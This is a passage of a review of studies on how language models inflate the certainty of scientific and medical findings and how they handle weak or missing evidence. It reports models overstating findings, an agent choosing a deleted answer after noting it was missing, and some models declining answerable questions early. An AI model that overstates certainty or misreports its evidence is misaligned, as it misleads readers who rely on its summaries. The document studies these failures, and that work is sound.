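Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a finding as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and Llama made X-ray sentences less certain more often than more certain.

Some changes would matter to a reader. One paper reported that specialty culture and peer influence appeared to be significant factors in antibiotic decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased this as the prescribing decision "is heavily influenced" by them. In news rewrites, Claude and Gemini often used phrases like "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano tended to keep phrases like "We find".

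However, the top rate of 75% includes many slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge found that one text expressed clearly more certainty, the distortion rate in news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Hedged sentences have more room to become more certain than firm ones do, which could have produced the imbalance by itself. The researchers tested this by comparing the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain findings more certain, but made only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already firm.

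Shortening explains part of the added certainty, because hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

Human journalists also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on published news versions of the findings and measured 23.9% distortion, compared with 44 to 75% for the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different information and aims, but it suggests that the models distort findings more than the reporting they were told to imitate.

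### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

People often summarize a summary or polish a draft several times, so Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each version with the original. Most of the change in research findings came in the first version, but inflation kept growing in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat.

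In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change looks minor, but the last version states as fact what the radiologist raised as a possibility. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the findings, so there were more hedges to lose, though the researchers did not establish that this was the cause.

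### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three companies on news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. The decreases in certainty equal the total distortion minus the increases.

| Percentage of rewrites | News, surer | News, less sure | X-rays, surer | X-rays, less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
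| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

On news, inflation fell from 50% with Claude Haiku to 32% with the larger Claude Opus, but using a larger model did not help with Gemini. GPT-5.4 made news findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, although on X-ray sentences it too leaned towards inflation.

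GPT-5.4 mini was both one of the models tested and the judge, so it might have favoured its own family's style. The researchers repeated the scoring with one of the older classifiers, which also ranked GPT-5.4 mini as the least distorting of the GPT models. Both sets of scores showed that, on news, GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

### Whole abstracts

The test closest to everyday use involved 500 abstracts from 2020, a year chosen so that people would have written them. The five original models paraphrased each abstract and also summarized it in one sentence, as if for a literature review. The judge matched the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version, then compared their certainty.

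Between 15 and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, a smaller share than for single sentences. But the changes were much more lopsided, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for every decrease. In whole X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed, and Llama 3.3 again lowered certainty slightly more often than it raised it.

These figures are less reliable than the sentence results because the researchers did not test this version of the judge against human ratings. This version may also miss cases where a summary leaves out a separate sentence about the study's limitations, a common way of losing uncertainty, because the summary then has no matching claim to compare.

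### Telling a model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues tried adding three instructions to their prompts for research findings, telling the model to keep the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing.

With the instructions about meaning and hallucination, the rewrites distorted findings less but still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. That would help someone averaging over thousands of summaries a lot, but it would help someone reading a single summary less, because about 40% of the rewrites still changed how sure the finding sounded.

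Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy backfired. Belem and colleagues added an instruction that was about as vague, "Do not hallucinate," and distortion did not rise. Vague requests for accuracy may therefore be less harmful than Peters and Chin-Yee's result suggested. However, the studies used different models and counted different faults, so a prompt could still preserve hedges while encouraging broader claims.

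### The conflict over temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that distortion of research findings rose by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, when they switched from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. Llama 3.3 was affected most.

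Both results could be right, since a summary can narrow a claim while stating it with more certainty. If a model changed "Shorter shifts may reduce medication errors" to "Among 40 nurses at one hospital, shorter shifts reduced medication errors", Peters and Chin-Yee would record an improvement, and Belem and colleagues would record inflation. The experiments also differed in their models, texts and the temperatures they compared with 0. Only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries in the earlier study used a temperature of 0.

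A simple explanation would cover both findings. At temperature 0, a model uses its most probable wording every time. For a medical trial, that may be a past-tense sentence about the patients, which would make broad claims rarer. For a news story, it may be "Researchers have found", which would remove the more cautious versions that random sampling sometimes produces. Testing this would require scoring the same summaries for both scope and certainty at several temperatures, which neither group did.

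Currently, lowering the temperature does not reliably keep a summary cautious, and many chatbots don't let users change the setting.

### Checking claims against the paper's own results

Comparing a summary with its source can't reveal an overclaim that was already in the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) examined how 22 models interpret abstracts of cancer research, which sometimes put a favourable spin on trial results. Spin influenced the models' interpretations more than those of human experts, and there was evidence that the models carried it into plain-language summaries. But they could generally recognize spin, and suitable prompts reduced its effect.

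Comparing summaries with abstracts can also be too strict a test. Grawitch objects that abstracts are unusually cautious. Scoring claims against the results in the body of the paper would deal with both problems.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that checks machine-learning papers for overstated claims. One model searches the body of a paper for text, tables and figures that bear on a claim from the abstract or introduction. Another compares the claim with that evidence and scores it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation.

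To train the system, eight language models annotated 10,641 claims from 872 papers. They scored each claim once using the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews. Seeing a review raised the score by only 0.03 on average. Two researchers with PhD-level expertise then rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This agreement is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample from a dataset of that size.

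James and colleagues illustrated the scores with a paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent sentences. They worded its finding four ways and kept the evidence the same.

| Wording of the finding | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| A formal proof that training makes embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| A "consistent inward movement" that "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.60 |
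| Embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are better defined | 0.20 |
| Observations "suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.10 |

The order is sensible because the paper contained experiments but no proof. However, the four versions differ in both what they claim and how firmly, so the example doesn't show how much a hedge alone would change the score.

The best scoring model, with 8 billion parameters, was off from the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so the difference between scores of 0.10 and 0.20 means little. Its scores correlated with the reference at 0.65, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5 mini without special training. Finding the evidence was harder, and the 20 passages that the best search model ranked highest contained only 48% of the relevant ones. The full system might therefore label a claim overstated because the search missed passages that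 support it.

James and colleagues scored claims by human researchers, but a tester could use their method to score sentences from a model's summary. If the abstract of the nurses' paper had included the claim that shorter shifts reduce medication errors, a summary repeating it would pass a comparison with the abstract. A system that compared the claim with the paper's results might detect that the evidence came from 40 nurses. It would probably need new training data first, because medical papers present evidence differently from machine-learning papers.

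## Judgements when evidence is weak, conflicting or missing

When the evidence does not settle a question, an accurate summary has to make that clear. Medical reviewers face such evidence so often that they have a standard scale for it, and researchers have used the reviewers' verdicts to test whether models avoid firm conclusions when the evidence doesn't support them.

### How reviewers grade evidence

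In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question, combine the results and state how far readers can rely on them. Many use GRADE, a framework with four levels of certainty. The last column below shows the kind of wording that Cochrane, an international organization that publishes such reviews, suggests for each level.

| Certainty | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
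| High | The true effect almost certainly lies close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The estimate says little about the true effect | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high grade, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have weak methods, disagree with each other, or tested different patients or outcomes from those in the question. They also lower it if the estimate is imprecise, which is usually why thin data get a lower grade, or if unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

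A certainty grade applies to one result, so a single treatment can have several. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two doses of one vaccine cut cases by 37% after one year (high certainty) and by 64% after two years (moderate certainty). The second figure comes from two trials with different results. Vaccinated people had 24% of the risk of unvaccinated people in one trial and 55% in the other, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The reviewers wrote "reduces" for both results and put the grades in brackets, so a summary that dropped the brackets would lose the difference in certainty.

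### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark called MedEvidence from 284 conclusions in 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. They gave 24 models the abstracts or full texts of the studies that the reviewers had used, and each model chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" means that the reviewers found no study with enough data to analyse, and "uncertain effect" means that they did an analysis but could not draw a conclusion.

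The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% interval 56 to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Accuracy rose steadily with the GRADE level of the evidence. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data". They did worst when it was "uncertain effect", where all 24 did poorly. They seldom chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference".

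One question compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of home isolation for pupils who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the interval was wide enough to include both benefit and harm. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on the same article, in which the estimated ratio for symptomatic infections was 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22). The model treated a failure to find a difference as evidence that there was none. It also used the wrong outcome, since the question included infections without symptoms.

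The link between accuracy and certainty of evidence arises partly from how the answers are distributed. Questions whose answer is "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" mostly have low certainty grades, so a model that avoids those two answers will automatically do worse on low-certainty evidence. The scoring also does not account for hedges. If reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer is "lower", and a model gets full marks for it even if it expresses no doubt.

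Some of the answer key is also debatable. Polzak and colleagues coded "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. For a question about drains after surgery, one trial gave conflicting results and another found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong, but its answer may have been better than the answer key's.

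Polzak and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told models to note each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. Models answered the final question from their own summaries of the studies, so some may have lost details they needed.

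A model can answer correctly when its evidence conflicts without showing that there is a conflict. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 science questions and had it state its confidence. Its average confidence was 85% with no supporting passage, 94.3% with an accurate one and 94.5% when they added sentences that contradicted the passage. Its accuracy was as high with the contradictions as without them, so its high confidence was reasonable, but a reader could not have told from that confidence that the passage contradicted itself.

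### "No evidence" as an answer

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used many more Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o turned about 8,500 abstracts into questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". In the main test, models answered these questions without access to the reviews. GPT-5 got 67.8% right, and GPT-4o-mini got 60.3%.

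| Correct answer | Questions | Share of GPT-5's answers of this kind that were right (precision) | Share of these questions it got right (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 84% | 76% | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 58% | 65% | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 30% | 37% | 0.33 |

Wang and Chen conclude that GPT-5 tends to answer confidently and reports uncertainty too rarely, but the table does not support this for the three-way question. If GPT-5 got 37% of the 1,054 "no evidence" questions right, and these were 30% of its "no evidence" answers, it must have given that answer about 1,300 times. It therefore said "no evidence" slightly too often, and most of those answers were wrong.

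The test is a poor measure of how GPT-5 interprets weak evidence, because the model was given no evidence to interpret. To answer correctly, it had to recall what the reviews had found, and it did better on reviews with more citations. The labels are also imperfect. Wang and Chen checked 100 of them by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the abstracts.

In a second, more direct test of grading, GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence for American Heart Association recommendations on a five-point scale. The association labels each recommendation by the strength of its evidence, from several randomized trials down to expert opinion. The model's average ratings were in roughly the right order, but they fell only from about 4.2 for the strongest category to between 3.6 and 3.8 for the weakest two. Someone who saw a rating of 3.7 would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation might rest on expert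 opinion alone.

### Removing the answer or the data

Another way to test a model is to remove part of a question it can answer. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted how often models chose it.

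| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Average confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Average confidence after the change | Wrong with over 80% confidence after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
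| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

Every model chose the new option less than 40% of the time. GPT-5 chose it less often than GPT-4o but was much less confident in its wrong answers.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe this as a test of missing clinical information, but they left the description of the patient complete. A doctor who knew the right answer would object that it was not on the list, and "insufficient information" would strictly be false. The results show that models tend to pick the best remaining option, but they are weak evidence about what models do when a patient's record is incomplete.

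In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the options the same but added warnings that details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only one percentage point, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. However, the warnings were untrue and accuracy hardly changed, so the models had little reason to become less confident.

Kim, Kim and Thorne gave GPT-4o arithmetic problems with worked solutions, then cut about half the sentences from each solution. Accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, while average confidence fell only from 99% to 96%.

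The most careful test of this kind, in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), uses newer models. Zhang and Li gave AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions about published datasets of gene activity in individual cells. They then deleted the data needed for each answer and used a statistic chosen in advance to check that the question could not be answered from the remaining data.

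One question was which of four genes marks the cells that line blood vessels in a tendon. The answer is PECAM1, but Zhang and Li had deleted it from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs, which covered five models. Only the three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 included a statement that the question could not be answered from the data.

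Across the 18 questions, three Claude models scored 95% with the full data and 83% with no data, so they already knew most of the answers. After the deletions, they still earned 77% of the credit. Their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and they still claimed that the data fully supported the answer in only 16% of runs. In 35% of runs they said that the data could not determine the answer, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs.

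Noticing a gap and declining to answer are therefore separate steps, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores them separately. In Zhang and Li's main experiment, the agents had to pick an option and could express doubt only in the accompanying fields. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit for unsupported answers fell by more than half, and accuracy on the full data did not change.

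The agents also had trouble with data that contradicted what they knew. When Zhang and Li edited the files to support a different answer, the Claude agents followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. A scientist might also distrust data that clash with established biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed the edited data from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but often gave the answer they already knew when they recognised the names.

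### Declining too little or too much

A model that always replied "insufficient evidence" would pass a test made up only of unanswerable questions, so a good test also includes questions that the data can answer. AbstentionBench (2025), a collection of 20 datasets, includes both kinds. In the version that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes, 3,678 of 8,220 questions are unanswerable, for reasons that include missing context, false premises, matters of opinion and facts that nobody knows. Only some of these questions therefore resemble cases where the data is too thin. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) found that fairly small open models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

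Newer models often decline correctly when they have the option. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use. Every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". Twelve of the questions have no answer in the data, and each model tried each of these three times.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions (of 36 runs) | Declined answerable questions about recognizing what an image shows | Declined answerable questions that need a calculation |
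|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined nearly all the unanswerable questions and few of the others. GPT-6 Astra declined every unanswerable question but also more than a third of the recognition questions. It usually did so after two or three steps and without looking at an image, so it was giving up early rather than judging the evidence to be weak. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash declined too rarely, in 20 and five of the 36 unanswerable runs respectively.

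*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge if a statistical result is firm enough to settle a claim, which is harder than judging whether an image shows something. It used 36 claims based on three studies of Alzheimer's disease. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each analysed the raw data, which covered 5,029 people, and judged every claim three times, calling it supported, contradicted or undetermined. Experts set the reference answers after checking how well each result held up under other reasonable analyses.

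Each model agreed with the experts in 79 of 108 judgements. Neither called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported, so all their errors were about whether the evidence was strong enough for a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times.

One claim was that people with both of two early signs of Alzheimer's disease in the brain develop dementia sooner than people with neither. Six of the 36 people with both signs developed dementia, compared with two of the 342 with neither. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and the experts called it supported. The estimated risk was 45 times as high for people with both signs, with a very wide interval from 9 to 230. But the claim concerned only the direction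 of the difference, and the whole interval was far above 1. A few cases can settle such a question if the difference between the groups is large enough. Here, if the eight cases had been distributed at random among the 378 people, six or more would have been in the group of 36 only about once in 80,000 times.

Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite mistake when testing whether a protein called tau builds up faster in the brains of people whose symptoms worsen faster. It found a positive link, but the interval just included zero. It still called the claim supported in all three runs, in one because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant. Those analyses reused the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence that a new sample would give the same result. When Zhong and colleagues redrew the participants at random 2,000 times, only 68% of the repeats supported the claim. GPT-6 Astra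 correctly called the claim undetermined.

The difference between the two models is less certain than the counts suggest. In both of these examples a model repeated the same mistake three times, so Claude Opus 5.5's 18 overconfident judgements could come from as few as six claims. The claims also all come from one group of patients.

### Scoring probabilities instead of verdicts

A verdict of "undetermined" can mean anything from near-even odds to evidence just short of convincing. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities instead. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, gives a model a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Other hypotheses concern genes that cancer cells need in order to grow, or links between genetic variants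 and human traits. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly is hidden from the model and serves as the correct answer. Half the hypotheses in each of the three fields are true.

The Brier score is the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

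The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually hold. If the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 90% or 50% gives 0.25, so exaggerating and hedging by the same amount worsen the expected score equally.

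Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had assigned 50% to every hypothesis, because their probabilities were too low on average, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence.

A model that gives a 15% probability to hypotheses that are true 40% of the time underestimates how likely they are, but it is also overconfident that they are false. A model that was hedging would keep its probabilities close to 50%. Low probabilities may be sensible outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of all measurements in the drug data showed a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues chose their hypotheses so that half would be true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

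### Reacting too strongly to one result

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's probability. They used the weight of evidence, which is the change in log-odds. In units called decibans, the weight is:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. After reading one result, it moves to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds have quadrupled, so the model has given the result a weight of 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. That is the weight of two red balls in the urn puzzle, where each red ball doubles the odds.

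To find out whether such moves were justified, the researchers grouped the updates by size and compared how often the hypotheses in each group were true. They compared only cases with similar starting probabilities, so a model's low starting point did not affect the comparison. The slope of the relationship is 1 if updates of 6 decibans correspond to a real difference of 6 decibans in the odds. A slope below 1 means that the model overreacts. If the slope is 0.5, the result in the example justified only 3 decibans, and the model should have moved from 20% to 33%.

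Every model had a slope below 1. The open model Qwen3 had the lowest, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell between 0.13 and 0.89. With a slope of 0.13, the move from 20% to 50% should have been only to 23%. The researchers queried the models separately at each step, so part of each change could be random variation unrelated to the new result, which would also lower the slope.

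The models usually updated their probabilities in the right direction, raising them after supporting results, lowering them after opposing results, and changing them little after inconclusive ones. They were worse at judging relevance. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements.

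A model can start with probabilities that are too low and still overreact to each result. If someone asks for its opinion after one striking experiment, it might give too strong an answer, even if its probabilities are too low on average.

### Training on a proper scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 32,000 examples from each field to produce the Ibis0 family of models. They used reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − θ)² to train two versions, one that states a probability immediately and one that reasons first. A third version, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

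All three versions beat the benchmark Brier score of 0.25 in every field. The classifier had the best Brier score (0.177) and the best AUC (0.820), ahead of Claude Opus 5. The two versions that write their answers were better calibrated. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the classifier. Reasoning before answering gave no advantage after training.

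The version that answers immediately also had the best slope, at 0.89, and was the only model whose interval included 1. The classifier made the best forecasts overall, but its slope of 0.41 shows that it reacted far too strongly to individual results.

It is unclear how well this training would carry over to other subjects. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field. In the genetics data, 53% of the hidden test results also appeared as evidence during training, though Igoe and colleagues report that removing them made little difference.

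### Doubtful numbers and firm sentences

A model can be underconfident in its probabilities and overconfident in its prose because these are separate outputs. For example, it might give a hypothesis a 65% probability when similar hypotheses prove true 80% of the time, and then summarize the evidence as "The drug lowers the activity of this gene." That probability is too low, but most readers would take the sentence as close to certain, and those who asked only for a summary would never see the probability.

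No study covered here has measured both a model's stated probabilities and the wording of its summaries on the same evidence. Igoe and colleagues collected probabilities but no summaries, while Belem and colleagues measured the wording of summaries without asking for probabilities. The medical exam test of GPT-5 comes fairly close. The model's stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy on the original questions, yet it chose a wrong option for 81% of the altered ones. But these two results come from different questions, and the model was choosing options rather than writing prose.

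In Zhang and Li's deletion experiment, the same runs showed both underconfidence and overconfidence. Without the relevant data, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit for the published answers, with an average confidence of 69. That confidence was a little low as a forecast of whether they would match the published answer. But the remaining data could no longer decide the question, so any definite answer was too strong.

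## Why models state weak findings firmly

Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models state weak findings firmly. Models may copy the habits of the text they learn from, or later training may reward firm answers. A model may also represent doubt internally but leave it out of the summary, or it may never receive the information that should have caused doubt. Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, so the results may not fully apply to summaries.

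### Habits learned from papers and news

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. If that text usually states findings more firmly than the evidence supports, a model that predicts it well will do the same.

Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through press releases, news and social media. Researchers may also overstate their own results in the parts of a paper that people read most. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score how strongly 14,149 articles from eight journals claimed their main result. The model scored each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion separately from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the discussion made the weakest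 claim. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

This seems to contradict Grawitch's view that abstracts are more cautious than discussions. Both could be right, because Thelwall scored only the main result, which researchers can hedge in a discussion while speculating about its wider uses.

GPT-OSS alone did all of Thelwall's scoring, and the scores were not checked against human readers. Thelwall considers a human check unnecessary because the question is how strong a model would rate a claim. But GPT-OSS read each whole article and gave all three scores in one reply, so the scores may partly reflect what discussion sections are usually like. No model wrote a summary in this study either, so it shows that there is firm wording for models to copy but doesn't show that they copy it.

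Imitation of human writing alone doesn't easily explain how much models overstate the certainty of findings. A model that imitated science journalists perfectly would change the certainty of findings about as often as they do, but the models that Belem and colleagues tested did so two to three times as often. Even when the models were only paraphrasing sentences from papers, they raised certainty 1.4 times as often as they lowered it, on average. Academic writing is full of hedges, so a model that imitated it should have kept them.

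Genre could still help explain why models distorted X-ray sentences less than research findings. Belem and colleagues point out that science news favours firm, attention-grabbing wording, while radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. Alternatively, models may have been trained on many general scientific claims and substitute a familiar phrasing, which they can't do for one patient's X-ray.

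A model's prior belief in a research finding does not explain why it inflates the finding's certainty. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each finding, and how certain they were. The answers had almost no relationship with how much the models changed the certainty of the findings (a correlation of about −0.1).

### Training on human preferences

The text that models learn from also can't easily explain why they differ so much. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, Claude 2 hardly broadened medical conclusions and Llama 3.3 broadened most of them, although both presumably learned from much of the same public text. Their developers' later training probably differed more.

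After the first stage of training produces a "base" model, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose hedged answers less often, the reward model will score them lower, and the language model can raise its score by leaving out hedges.

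Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in 2023, when they gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with preference training. The base and fine-tuned versions used more hedges than boosters, which are words such as "certainly" that strengthen a claim. The preference-trained version used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

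They also had an open reward model score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. No answer followed these openings, so some of the differences may reflect how odd the fragments looked.

The human choices behind reward models were much less lopsided. In four collections of comparisons, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. People therefore seem to dislike hedges but not to prefer boosters, which favours plain statements such as "A is best", the usual form of an overconfident summary.

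People may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse, since unsure writers are more often wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) largely removes this problem by testing how reward models treat hedges on answers known to be right or wrong. The reward models penalized the hedge itself. All of them scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

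### Before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six recent open models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of factual knowledge. Each base model answered from a bare prompt, and its chatbot version answered first from the same prompt and then in the usual chat format.

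The researchers measured calibration by sorting the probabilities a model gave to answer options into ten bands. In each band, they compared the average probability with the share of options that were right. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, giving more weight to bands with more options.

| Calibration error, percentage points | Base model | Chatbot version, bare prompt | Chatbot version, chat format |
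|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning made calibration worse in all six models, by 13 points on average, and the chat format worsened it by nearly 3 more. The decline was smaller in the larger model of each family, so these figures may overstate the problem for much larger models.

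The chat format may raise a model's confidence partly by presenting an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answers either as its own replies or inside the user's message. The models were more confident in the answers that appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how confidence was measured. An agent that has just written a conclusion about a dataset might overrate it for the same reason, though the models in this study did not analyse datasets.

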